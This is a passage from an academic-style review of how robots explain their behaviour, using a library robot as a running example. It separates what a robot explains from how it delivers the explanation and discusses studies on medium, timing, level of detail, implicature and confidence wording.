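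Pramanick and colleagues expected dissociated explanations to seem incomplete and contradictory ones to seem incorrect. The answers on correctness were consistent with this, as "no" was more common after contradictory explanations than chance would predict. They do not report which condition did worse on sufficiency.

The breakdown is also inconsistent with the overall test statistic, 30.75. It lists how far each answer deviated from what chance would predict, and the squares of these deviations should add up to at least that statistic. They add up to about 7, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The test also treats the three answers from each participant as if they came from different people. The paper presents its analysis as preliminary, and the results suggest that mismatches between media matter but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

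Even a firmer result would not establish the cause. In the television example, the contradictory sentence was also false, since the remote control had caused the robot's failure. Participants had watched the robot fail and may have rejected the sentence as untrue regardless of the image. To separate the effect of falsehood from that of contradiction, an experiment would need to pair a false sentence with a matching false image.

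Such mismatches occur when different programs produce the text and the image. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, used the REFLECT method to write explanations with an LLM. In one case, the text said the robot could not find a remote control, although the robot had detected it under a book. They labelled 260 pairs, each containing an explanation and either the robot's plan or what it had detected, and found contradictions in 29. Some of the explanations came from human experts.

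They then trained a neural network to judge whether the plan or the image supports the text, contradicts it or does neither. If the image neither supports nor contradicts the text, the system looks for an image from another moment that supports it. If the plan or the image contradicts the text, the system discards the LLM's text and uses a template: "The robot failed to complete TASK because it was unable to perform ACTION", followed by the time.

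The network scored 0.87 for detecting contradictions on the full set of test examples, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. On types of task that it had not met in training, it scored only 0.52. The system would therefore be least reliable in situations that nobody prepared for, which is where a designer most needs it.

The template is safe because it contains so little information. It names the action that failed but not the cause, and Das and colleagues found that knowing the cause helps people most when they try to identify a fault. Using the template to make the media agree therefore makes the content worse. Pramanick and Rossi suggest an alternative for future work, which is to send the contradiction back to the LLM and ask for a new text. A designer could also avoid many contradictions by choosing the reason once, storing it, and producing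 both the sentence and the image from that record.

### What a body adds and what a room rules out

A robot in the room can point at the object it is talking about, whereas someone looking at text, photographs or diagrams on a screen has to work out which part of the room they refer to. If there are five chairs in the aisle, pointing and saying "that one" is quicker than describing the right chair and leaves less room for error. Pramanick and colleagues mention earlier systems that used movement to show what a robot could not handle, and gaze and gestures to show which way it was about to go.

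The table compares six media. Most of the entries follow from how the media work and have not come out of experiments.

| Medium | Suits | Does not suit | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Reasons, rules, conditions and alternatives | Exact places and shapes | Noise, distance, hearing loss, a silent reading room |
| Text on a screen | The same as speech, with time to reread it | Picking out an object in the room | Distance, poor sight, a screen that faces away |
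| Pointing | Picking out an object | The reason why it matters | Poor sight, an arm that is carrying something |
| Gaze or head movement | The direction in which the robot is looking | Telling apart objects that are close together | Poor sight, a robot without a recognisable head |
| Replaying a movement | The point at which an action fails | Rules and faults inside the robot | Poor sight, lack of space, the risk of causing damage again |
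| Projection onto the floor or a table | Sizes, limits and places | Causes, unless the symbols are familiar | Poor sight, bright light, an uneven or cluttered surface |

Speech is the only medium in the table that works for a blind visitor. But "that one" means nothing to someone who cannot see the robot's arm, so the robot has to specify the chair and its location. A deaf visitor can read the same description on the screen. Both cases require different words as well as a different medium, so a robot that stores only finished sentences would have nothing suitable to say.

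A visitor at the far end of the aisle may see the robot's arm move but be unable to read its screen. The robot can use its arm to attract attention, then give the reason on its screen once the visitor comes closer.

### Fixing the medium per task, per person or per moment

A designer still has to decide how often the medium should change. The simplest rule is to use one medium for each task, such as projection when sizes matter and speech otherwise. Ngo's results give little reason to match the medium to the type of failure. The medium's effect on human likeness did not differ significantly between failures (p = 0.57), although with 24 participants the study could have detected only a large difference.

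It makes sense for a robot to use the same medium with a person every time if the reason for choosing it lasts. A deaf visitor will still need text tomorrow, and a robot that meets the same people repeatedly could learn which medium each prefers. But speech may be a poor choice even for a visitor who likes it, if they are on the phone or standing next to somebody who is trying to read.

A robot that chooses a medium afresh each time can adapt to noise, to where people are looking and to whether they can see its screen, provided it can detect these things. Its mistakes would be hard to predict, though, and people may miss an explanation if they don't know whether it will appear on the floor, on the screen or in the air. A compromise would be to give each person a usual medium and switch only when something blocks it. None of these experiments compared such policies. To do so, researchers would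 have to give people the same facts under each policy over many encounters and ask them afterwards why the robot had stopped.

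## Deciding when to explain

The library robot has stopped at the chair, chosen its reasons and picked a medium. It still has to decide whether this stop needs an explanation at all, when to give it, and whether to give all the reasons together.

Whether to explain is a decision about content. If a robot doesn't say why it stopped, people keep whatever beliefs they already had about the stop. When to explain is a decision about delivery, because "A chair blocks the aisle" gives the same reason now or ten seconds later. If the robot splits an explanation into parts, the listener ends up with the same beliefs as after one long explanation, but the robot has to choose which reasons the listener can do without until the later parts arrive.

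### Which situations call for an explanation

A trigger is the event or rule that makes a robot start an explanation. The simplest trigger is a request, made aloud or with a button, but people may not ask. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a study of a social robot that explained its behaviour on request. Participants hesitated to ask for explanations, even though the researchers had told them to.

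A robot that explains without being asked needs to know which situations call for an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos covering seven types of situation. The study's public data set, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), lists four videos of successes and two of each other type.

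| Type of situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Success | The robot brings the tea that the user asked for. |
| Error | The user asks for film recommendations, and the robot talks about restaurant bookings. |
| Inability | The crisps are too high for the robot to reach. |
| Suboptimal behaviour | The robot grasps an object slowly, with unnecessary movements. |
| Norm violation | The robot drives between two people who are talking, and they have to step back. |
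| Unforeseen circumstances | The robot reaches a door with an out-of-order sign. |
| Uncertainty | The robot is unsure which way to go. |

After each video, participants rated from 1 to 5 six ways the robot could respond: apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except normal success. The other responses suited far fewer situations.

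How strongly participants wanted an explanation also differed significantly between situations. In *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from the doctoral training centre STAI CDT, Wachowiak gives norm violations and uncertainty about how to fulfil a request as examples of when people want one. Participants' preferences did not correlate significantly with their general attitude to robots, so a designer can reasonably start from the situation in deciding when a robot should explain.

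Surveys like this may overstate demand for explanations. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) warns that people who are offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because doing so seems to have no downside. The participants in the video study did not want explanations for everything, but they had no work of their own for the robot to interrupt.

Stange and Kopp tested how explanations change people's views of a robot's behaviour, rather than asking people what they want. In their online study with 97 participants, explanations made three of four undesirable behaviours seem significantly more desirable, but had no significant effect on behaviours that people already liked. Explanations therefore seem to help most when the robot's behaviour looks wrong, which is also when people ask for them.

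A designer might let an LLM judge whether a situation needs an explanation. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the 16 videos. Its ratings for explaining why followed much the same order as the participants', with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. However, it rated saying what was happening or what came next 1.8 points higher than people did on the five-point scale, so a robot that followed these ratings would have talked far too much. GPT-4 also did worse when given frames and dialogue from the videos instead of descriptions, with the average correlation across all six responses falling from 0.82 to 0.57. Newer models may well do better.

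### The expected-next-action rule

Wang and colleagues, whose survey linked surprise to the demand for explanations, turned this link into a trigger for robots. The robot stores a set of expected next actions for every action *a*, written N(a). If it is about to do *b* after *a*, it applies this rule:

If b is not in N(a), explain b and add b to N(a).

The sets can start empty, in which case the robot explains every pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs. A designer can also fill them beforehand with pairs that people expect, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can keep separate sets for each user, since the person who gave an order knows more about it than someone who did not hear it.

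Suppose the library robot has just accepted a request for a book. Its designer has entered "drive" as the expected action after "accept request", and "take book" as the expected action after "drive". The set for "stop" is empty. Here is what happens over the next five steps, with the same reader nearby throughout:

| Step | What the robot does | Expected next actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives into the aisle | drive | Silence |
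| 2 | Stops at a chair | take book | Explains about the chair and adds "stop" to the set for "drive" |
| 3 | Drives on after the reader moves the chair | none | Explains that the aisle is free and adds "drive" to the set for "stop" |
| 4 | Stops at a wet patch on the floor | take book, stop | Silence |
| 5 | Turns back | drive | Explains about the wet floor and adds "turn back" to the set for "stop" |

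The explanation at step 3 is useless because the reader has just moved the chair. At step 4, the reader could fetch someone to dry the floor, but the robot says nothing because it has already explained one stop. It mentions the wet floor only as it leaves.

The rule assumes that the robot never needs to repeat an explanation, but a person may not have heard it or may have forgotten it. The rule also treats a stop for a new reason as already explained. A designer could store the reason with each pair of actions, so that stopping for a chair and stopping for a wet floor would count separately. The robot could also delete pairs after a while.

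The algorithm as printed has two further faults. First, it checks a whole plan when the robot adopts it and adds the new pairs immediately. If the robot then abandons the plan, it will treat some actions as expected even though nobody has heard them explained. Second, the algorithm compares actions only within a plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. The library example assumes a designer has corrected both faults. Wang and colleagues have tested the rule only in a software prototype.

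### Whether one explanation is enough

Khanna and colleagues tested what happens when a robot explains a failure fully once and then says less. Participants worked with the robot for four rounds, in five groups of 11. For three groups, the level of explanation stayed the same in every round. The other two heard the full explanation in the first round and shorter ones afterwards.

The results for one type of failure bear directly on the rule. The robot could not reach the place on the shelf where an object belonged. The full explanation said so, while the short one was only "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". This failure occurred in the first round and again in the third, when the groups solved it as follows:

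| What the group heard | Solved it in the third round |
|---|---|
| The full explanation every time | 8 of 11 |
| The full explanation in round 1, then a gradual reduction | 2 of 11 |
| The full explanation in round 1, then short ones | 4 of 11 |
| Short explanations every time | 2 of 11 |

One full explanation two rounds earlier had little or no lasting effect. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the groups with shortened explanations performed comparably to the group that always heard the full one, but that is hard to reconcile with the difference between 2 of 11 and 8 of 11 (p = 0.03, Fisher's exact test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Although the groups are small, the results do not support dropping an explanation after one use.

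When the robot could not pick up an object, everyone in every group solved the problem, presumably because the robot obviously needed someone to hand it the object. A robot can therefore stop explaining such problems sooner than problems whose solution is not obvious.

### Before or after a failure

A robot may be able to explain a problem before the problem makes it fail. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared warnings before a failure with explanations after it. They filmed a Fetch robot that had to take a screw from a bin and put it into a tray of gearbox parts. An experimenter caused one of three problems: an empty bin, a bin that moved while the robot was looking for screws, or a tray out of reach.

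A behaviour tree controlled the robot. In two of the three conditions, the robot spoke only after an action had failed, either giving no reason or naming the failed action. In the third, the tree also checked the robot's assumptions as it worked, such as the assumption that the camera image was up to date. When an assumption proved false, the robot explained the problem instead of attempting an action that would probably fail.

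Each of the 186 online participants watched three videos, which together covered all three conditions and all three problems.

| | Afterwards, no reason | Afterwards, with the failed action | Beforehand, with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the sentence | "I could not complete my task." | I could not do X because I was not able to do Y. | There is a problem, so I will not be able to do X. |
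| Identified the empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust in the robot (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The warnings did best on every measure, but they also had better content. When the bin was empty, the robot that spoke after failing said it could not pick the screw because it had not been able to detect it. Just over half of the participants in that condition concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. The warning was based on a check that identified the cause, so its better content could explain the whole improvement in understanding.

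People's ratings of an explanation's timing also reflect its content. The two explanations given after the failure came at the same moment, but people rated the timing of the one that included a reason significantly higher (p = 0.0048). To measure the effect of timing alone, researchers would have to play the same sentence, such as "The tray is too far away", before the failure for some people and after it for others.

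The study also doesn't test the main risk of warnings, false alarms, because every video contained a real problem. A robot that warns too early may report a problem that it could have solved itself or that was about to disappear. One participant accepted a delay because they thought the robot might be looking for a way to finish its task before reporting the problem.

An early explanation is most useful when the listener still has time to act on it. If the library robot sees the chair from the end of the aisle and says so, the reader can move it before the robot has to stop. An early warning doesn't help if nobody is near the chair.

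### Explaining in parts

A robot with several reasons to give can spread them over the task. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary voice assistant that helps a man called Mark get ready for work. He has run out of coffee beans, his car has broken down and he has an early meeting. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, the meeting when it is time for breakfast, and the car when he needs to call a taxi.

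Online explanation generation spreads the corrections used in model reconciliation over the course of the robot's plan. The robot works out which plan the listener expects and finds the first action that differs from its own plan. Just before that action, it gives the corrections that make the action understandable. It then updates its estimate of the listener's beliefs and looks for the next difference.

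With M_L for the listener's picture of the task and e₁, e₂ and so on for the parts of the explanation, the robot chooses part e_k so that

the plan expected from M_L + e₁ + … + e_k matches the robot's plan up to step t_k,

where t_k is the step that the listener would otherwise find puzzling.

A robot has to give some corrections together. The visitor at the library desk needs to hear about both the chair and the rule against pushing furniture before the robot waits. But if the robot has to scan the book before taking it off the shelf, it can explain the scan when it reaches the shelf.

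Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three versions of the method:

- **Whole plan so far:** each part has to make sense of the next action without making earlier actions look wrong.
- **Next action only:** each part has to make sense of the next action alone, on the assumption that busy people do not reconsider earlier ones.
- **Any suitable plan:** the listener may see several plans as equally good, and the robot stays silent as long as its actions fit one of them.

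They tested these versions with a simulated Mars rover. Participants supervised it and judged which of its 30 actions were questionable, while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random and deserved to be questioned. Some of the others looked odd because the introduction had left out facts such as the rover's limited storage space and the need to calibrate its camera. For comparison, one group received the whole explanation at the start, and another received it in random parts spread evenly over the task.

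| How the robot explained | Corrections in total | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 5 | 80.4% | 7.26 |
| In random parts | 5 | 74.6% | 8.79 |
| In parts, whole plan so far | 6 | 85.8% | 5.25 |
| In parts, next action only | 5 | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| In parts, any suitable plan | 3 | 87.2% | 4.94 |

The three versions of the method led to more correct judgments than the other two approaches (p < 0.001). Participants also reported a lower workload with them on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (p = 0.0068). Giving random parts of the explanation did worse than giving all of it at the start (p = 0.043 for correct judgments). Dividing an explanation into small portions therefore does not help by itself, because people need each fact when it becomes relevant.

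The amount of content also varied, from three corrections to six, but three of the groups received five each. Among these three, accuracy was lowest with random parts, higher with everything at the start, and highest when each part came just before the action it explained. This is better evidence for an effect of timing than the comparison of warnings with later explanations, where the reasons also changed. The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded 56, mostly or entirely for failing to identify the random actions, which left 94 people spread about evenly across the groups.

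Spreading out an explanation has practical limits. For the version that considers the whole plan so far, the researchers used a faster search that has to work out every part of the explanation before the robot sets off, because a later part may require changing an earlier one. The search therefore cannot account for things the robot discovers on the way, such as a chair. Someone who arrives halfway through the task will also have missed the earlier parts.

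### Interrupting or staying silent

Every explanation takes some of the listener's attention, and silence can leave the listener with a costly misunderstanding. Let p be the probability that people will misunderstand the situation without an explanation, S the cost of that misunderstanding and I the cost of interrupting them. If the explanation would prevent the misunderstanding, it is worth giving when

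p × S > I.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a person does not realise they could help, in which case the robot will lose 60 seconds if it stays silent. By staying silent, it would lose 30 seconds on average. If speaking would distract one person for 10 seconds, the robot should speak. If it would distract eight people for 10 seconds each, they would lose 80 seconds in total, so the robot should not speak. It could still put the explanation on a screen that only the nearest person will notice, so whether to explain can depend on the medium.

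This calculation gives a robot's time the same value as a reader's, which a library might reject. It also changes when somebody could get hurt. If a visitor is about to squeeze in front of the robot as it sets off, even a small chance of a collision justifies speaking in a silent reading room.

Designers have little evidence for measuring these drawbacks. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) warns that explanations inserted at random points can make software worse to use, which fits the poor result for random parts in the rover experiment. Participants in that experiment had other work to do, but every group received explanations, so the experiment cannot show when giving no explanation would have been better.

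The probability of a misunderstanding may be easier to estimate. *Predicting When and What to Explain* used eye movements from a virtual cooking task to predict whether a person was confused or the software agent working with them was making errors. The predictions worked best with three to five seconds of data. Stange and Kopp suggest that the robot's initiative and timing should depend on the user's preferences and on the behaviour itself, such as whether it is noisy or disruptive, or whether the robot is doing it for the first time. The library robot could then explain its first stop aloud and show the explanations for later stops on its screen, as long as people who need the reason again can still find it there.

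## Cases that belong to both decisions

Some of a robot's choices about an explanation are easy to classify as content or delivery. It is harder to classify how much detail to give, how to suit experts and beginners, what a phrase implies and how sure to sound. Under the working definition, two versions differ in content, and not just delivery, if a person who fully understood one would form different beliefs about why the robot acted than a person who fully understood the other.

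### Level of detail

Suppose a visitor asks the library robot to be brief, and it shortens "A chair is in my way, and I may not push furniture" to "A chair is in my way." The visitor no longer learns about the rule, so a request that sounds like one about style has changed the content. Shortening preserves the content only if all it removes is wordiness, as when "due to the fact that" becomes "because".

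Researchers have proposed schemes for varying the level of detail systematically. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, did this for a mobile robot that describes its routes through three connected buildings. It can vary three things:

- **Abstraction:** it describes the route in map coordinates, in distances and angles, in left and right turns, or in named places such as corridors and kitchens.
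- **Locality:** it covers the whole route, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one place.
- **Specificity:** it gives a general picture, a summary for each floor, or an account of every stretch.

This makes 36 combinations. For a journey between two offices, a detailed version for a researcher lists seven steps, including a lift, a bridge and a kitchen. A short version for someone who walked along with the robot is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." The short version omits the bridge and the kitchen but adds a distance and a time, so it is not an abridgement of the detailed one.

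These descriptions cover what the robot did, not why, so the test is whether listeners end up with the same beliefs about the route. Abstraction can change those beliefs, although it looks most like delivery because Rosenthal and colleagues define it as a choice of vocabulary. "I turned left after 8.5 metres" and "I turned left after the kitchen" convey different facts unless the listener has a map. The only feature of the program meant to leave the message unchanged is its random choice of verbs, which avoids repetition. Choosing between "went through" and "took" for a corridor is harmless, but choosing between "visited" and "passed" for a room can change the message, because "visited" presumably means the robot went in.

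Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, object that the route scheme is hard-coded for travelling through buildings. They propose three more general axes: abstraction, specificity and verbosity. The two schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Axis | What a listener gains or loses along it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Abstraction | Exact positions and distances, or the names of places |
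| Rosenthal and colleagues | Locality | Parts of the route |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Specificity | The separate stretches of the route |
| Sridharan and Meadows | Abstraction | Grid cells and parts of objects, or only rooms and whole objects |
| Sridharan and Meadows | Specificity | Considerations, such as the robot's energy level as well as how crowded a corridor is |
| Sridharan and Meadows | Verbosity | Earlier actions, and the conditions and effects of each action |

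All six axes affect the content of an explanation. Sridharan and Meadows acknowledge that moving along their axes changes both the information in an explanation and its format. Yet in their method, the robot first chooses a position on the axes, to settle how the explanation will be structured, and then determines what to describe. The first choice therefore already decides part of the content.

The same request can affect either what a robot explains or how it explains it. In one of their examples, a simulated baking robot described how it had made biscuits, and a user asked it to be concise. It mainly replaced descriptions such as "yellow small ingredient bowl" with labels such as "bowl5". Anyone who knows the labels loses nothing important, so this mostly changed the delivery. When the user asked it to be even more concise, it dropped whole steps, such as opening the oven, which changed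 the content.

The sample replies in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* also show that raising "verbosity" can add facts. At low verbosity the robot reported only "Error occurred", and at high verbosity it added that it could not put the item on the shelf. Five of ten participants resolved the error when the dialogue ended in a terse justification, and eight of ten did when it ended in a detailed one. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

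Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues explicitly define the level of detail as the number of facts the program retrieves. Their longest rule-written texts would take about 12 minutes on average to read aloud, so a robot may have to cut facts for the sake of delivery. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, an LLM is told to reduce detail without changing an explanation's "core idea", but it still has to select which facts belong to the core.

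### What changes between a short and a full explanation

Khanna and colleagues designed their shelf-filling experiment to compare levels of explanation, but other things changed along with the level. A two-armed Baxter robot and a participant had to put 16 household objects on a shelf, and the researchers arranged for the robot to fail with nine of them. It shook its head or made some other movement each time, and then explained. This is how it explained that an object was too heavy:

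| Level | Explanation | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It can't carry the object. | "Carry it for me" |
| Middle | It can't carry the object because it is too heavy for its arm. | "Can you carry the object for me?" |
| High | It can pick up the object but can't carry it because it is too heavy for its arm. | "Can you carry the object for me and place it on the shelf?" |

In the first of four rounds, 11 people heard low-level explanations, 11 heard middle-level ones and 33 heard high-level ones. This is how many solved each problem:

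| Level | Object could not be picked up | Object too heavy to carry | Place on the shelf out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Middle | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| High | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 20 of 33 |

For heavy objects, the high level did significantly better than the middle one (p = 0.0022), although both gave the cause. The high level added the last successful step and a request that told people where to put the object. When the place was out of reach, the high-level request again specified the location, and Khanna and colleagues think that some participants who failed had used the upper shelf by mistake. The clearer instructions could therefore explain much of the benefit. The requests also varied in politeness, from "Place it for me" to a question beginning "Can you". The experiment shows that the combination of content and wording matters,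 but it doesn't isolate the effect of each part.

Participants' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.29), so ratings alone would not have revealed the large differences in success. It can also be unclear whether ratings reflect an explanation's content or its delivery. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that one type of explanation scored higher than another on completeness, and attributes this to a balance of contextual detail, which is part of content, and clarity, which is largely a matter of delivery.

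The later rounds of the shelf experiment test whether a short explanation works better for people who have already heard the full one. Here the published table contradicts the text. According to the text, when a place was out of reach in round 3, both groups whose explanations had become shorter did better than the group that always heard short ones. It also reports that the group that heard no words at all in round 4 did worse than before. Both statements fit the table only if its results for rounds 3 and 4 are the wrong way round. With the rounds switched, the figures for places out of reach are:

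| What the group heard | Solved it in round 3 | Solved it in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low level every time | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Middle level every time | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| High level every time | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| High, middle, low, then no words | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| High once, then low | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

This correction weakens the earlier conclusion, based on the table as printed, that one full explanation has little or no lasting effect. In round 3, 12 of the 22 people who had once heard the full explanation solved the problem after a short one, compared with 2 of the 11 who had only heard short ones (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test). The benefit seems to have faded by round 4, and a wordless head shake was not enough. A robot may be able to shorten an explanation after giving it in full once, but it should still give one.

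The result also complicates the verdict on level of detail. If a listener remembers the full explanation, "I can't place the object" can remind them of the cause, so the short version leads to the same beliefs as the long one, but a newcomer wouldn't learn the cause from it. Because the same cut can change only the delivery for one person and the content for another, a designer has to consider what a particular listener knows when applying the working definition.

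### Experts and beginners

Experts and beginners may need different kinds of facts, so adding facts for experts and removing them for beginners may not be enough. A description of a device, for example, can list its parts or explain the process by which it works, and removing facts from one does not produce the other.

Suppose the library robot cannot read the label on a book because sunlight is falling on its scanner. It could tell a technician, "My light sensor is saturated," and a visitor, "I read labels by shining a light on them, and the sun is too bright for me to see the reflection." The visitor, who is a beginner, gets the longer explanation and now knows enough to lower the blind.

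Rosenthal and colleagues similarly note that roboticists may want exact coordinates, while other people in the building may find room numbers useful. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system that uses an LLM to narrate a robot's experiences. It has different modes and levels of abstraction for users ranging from people with no experience of robots to experts.

Giving a different kind of fact changes the content of an explanation, but replacing a technical term with an everyday one doesn't have to. "My light sensor is dazzled" makes the same claim as "My light sensor is saturated" in friendlier words. However, even a visitor who understands both sentences may not realise that sunlight is the cause. The technician can probably infer this, but the robot has to tell the visitor. Supplying that missing step in the reasoning is a decision about content, whereas explaining a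 word is a decision about delivery.

### What the wording implies

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) showed how people convey more than their words literally mean. He called this extra meaning an implicature. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, listeners look for a further meaning that would make sense of it.

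Grice's most relevant example is a review of a singer. Instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home sweet home", the reviewer writes that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of the song. The reader wonders why the reviewer chose such a roundabout phrase over "sang", and concludes that the performance was terrible.

Grice makes a similar distinction between what and how. His expectations about information, truth and relevance concern what a speaker says, while clarity concerns how the speaker says it. But in the review, the critic conveys the criticism through how they write.

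The library robot could do the same by accident. Suppose a template turns "I stopped" into "I caused my wheels to cease turning." Both sentences are literally true, but the second may make a visitor suspect that something was wrong with the brakes. The visitor would then believe something different about the stop, so by the working definition the content has changed. This conclusion depends on counting implicatures as part of full understanding. A designer should count them, because visitors act on what they infer as well as what they hear.

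Several of Grice's other examples have counterparts in robotics:

- **Vagueness can suggest ignorance.** Someone who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" implies that they don't know the town. If the robot shortens "a chair" to "something", people may conclude that it could not identify the object. Removing a detail can therefore add a false belief.
- **Too much assurance can suggest doubt.** A person who insists that a fact is certain and lists the evidence may sound less sure than one who simply states it. A robot that adds "confirmed by two sensors" could have the same effect.
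- **Putting two facts side by side can suggest a connection.** If a driver is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver assumes that it may be open. A robot that mentions its stop and a chair in the same breath suggests a cause in the same way. Grice notes that speakers can cancel an implicature, as the robot would by admitting that it doesn't know why it stopped.

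The order of facts can also imply a cause. "A chair fell over and I stopped" suggests that the robot reacted to the chair, while "I stopped and a chair fell over" suggests that the robot may have knocked it down. Under the working definition, order counts as delivery, but that is safe only when a word such as "because" states how the facts are related.

How far people reason about robots in this way is uncertain. They may blame an odd phrase on clumsy programming and infer nothing from it. But the bystander who took Pepper's automatic "pardon" for politeness did look for an intention behind it, so a designer cannot assume that people will ignore such phrases.

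### How sure the robot sounds

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that turns the strength of a robot's preferences into words. The robot chooses its next movement using several small programs called Advisors, each representing one consideration. When no fixed rule determines the choice, each Advisor scores every possible movement from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the movement with the highest total.

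To see how much a consideration favours the chosen movement, WHY calculates

t = (c − c̄) / σ,

where c is the Advisor's score for that movement, c̄ the average of its scores for all the possible movements, and σ their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. In this example from the paper, the robot has four options and chooses the last one:

| Consideration | Scores for the four options | t for the chosen one | Wording |
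|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0, 1, 1, **10** | 1.49 | "want" |
| Get away from obstacles | 0, 8, 9, **10** | 0.71 | Left out |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2, 0, 10, **2** | −0.34 | Left out |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3, 10, 1, **0** | −0.78 | "don't want" |
| Total | 5, 19, 21, **22** | | |

WHY uses "want" for values above 0.75 and "really want" above 1.5, with matching phrases for opposition. It omits considerations with values between −0.75 and 0.75. Here the robot explains that it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been, but decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target. The obstacle Advisor gave this movement the maximum score, but it scored two of the alternatives almost as high, so the explanation doesn't mention it. The same value therefore determines both the content of the explanation, by including or omitting a reason, and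 how strongly that reason is worded.

If someone asks how sure the robot is, WHY combines two measures:

L = (0.5 − G) × T.

G measures disagreement and equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all possible points that the chosen movement received. The movement received 22 of 40 points, so G is 0.495, close to the maximum of 0.5. T is the number of standard deviations by which the movement's total exceeds the average total, here 0.66. The result is about 0.003, and the robot answers, "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict."

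These hedges are content under the working definition. A companion who hears "I really want to get close to our target" believes that this reason weighed more than if the robot had said "I want to". If the robot says that its reasons conflict, the companion learns that it almost chose another movement. If a designer removed the hedges to make the robot sound more competent, people would form false beliefs about how it had decided.

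Choosing a phrase for a given strength is a matter of delivery, but mistakes can affect the content. Korpan and colleagues set the cut-offs by inspecting thousands of decisions. They call these cut-offs ad hoc and had not yet tested them on people. In simulated journeys to 230 destinations, the robot rated its confidence as low in 55 per cent of the decisions that no fixed rule had settled, and as high in only 2 per cent. Different cut-offs would make it sound more confident without changing its reasoning.

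The formula for disagreement also fails to distinguish shared support from shared opposition. If every Advisor gave the chosen movement 1 point out of 10 and the other movements even less, p would be 0.1 and G only 0.18. WHY would treat this as strong agreement and could say it has "many reasons" for a movement that every Advisor opposed.

Some hedges express politeness rather than doubt. In "I'm afraid I can't get past this chair", the words "I'm afraid" are polite, so they belong to the decision about how to explain. "I think there is a chair in my way" could express either politeness or doubt, and a listener cannot tell which. A robot can avoid this ambiguity by saying "I think" only when it is unsure.

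### Whether any delivery is neutral

These cases suggest a general objection to separating what a robot explains from how it explains it. Every wording, pause, tone of voice or decision to use a screen may imply something. If no delivery is neutral, any change to it might alter what people believe, so a designer cannot adjust delivery alone.

The objection is overstated. Grice argues that most implicatures depend on what a speaker says and remain when the wording changes. Those that depend on clarity, as in the review of the singer, are the exception. Moving "because a chair blocks the aisle" before or after "I stopped" is unlikely to change what anyone believes about the stop. So is using a warmer voice, even if it makes people like the robot more.

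The boundary between content and wording can also be useful without being exact. Designers use it to decide which parts of an explanation they have to check against the robot's log. Treating a harmless change of wording as content leads to an unnecessary check, while treating a change of content as wording may let a false claim reach the listener. The second mistake is usually worse, so a borderline case should count as content until there is evidence that it is harmless. However, designers who treated everything as content would have to check every new sentence from scratch and would lose much of the benefit of separating the two decisions.

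Many borderline cases can be divided into a part to settle with the content and a part to leave open:

| Case | Settle with the content | Leave to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Which facts to include and how precise they must be | Sentence length and repetition |
| Expertise | Which kinds of facts and which steps of the reasoning this listener needs | Technical or everyday words for the same thing |
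| Implication | Which conclusions the listener must not draw | Any wording that avoids them |
| Confidence | How strong each reason was and how close the decision was | Phrases that people reliably match to those strengths |

If a designer still cannot tell whether two versions of an explanation differ in content, they can give each version to a different group of visitors and ask them why the robot stopped. The answers may differ only because one version contains an unfamiliar word, so the designer should explain any such words and ask again. If the answers still differ, the designer should treat the choice between the versions as a decision about content.

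## How a robot models its listener and adapts

The library robot cannot know in advance which reasons, words and moment will suit a particular visitor. It can observe how the visitor reacts and adjust, which turns explaining into a loop:

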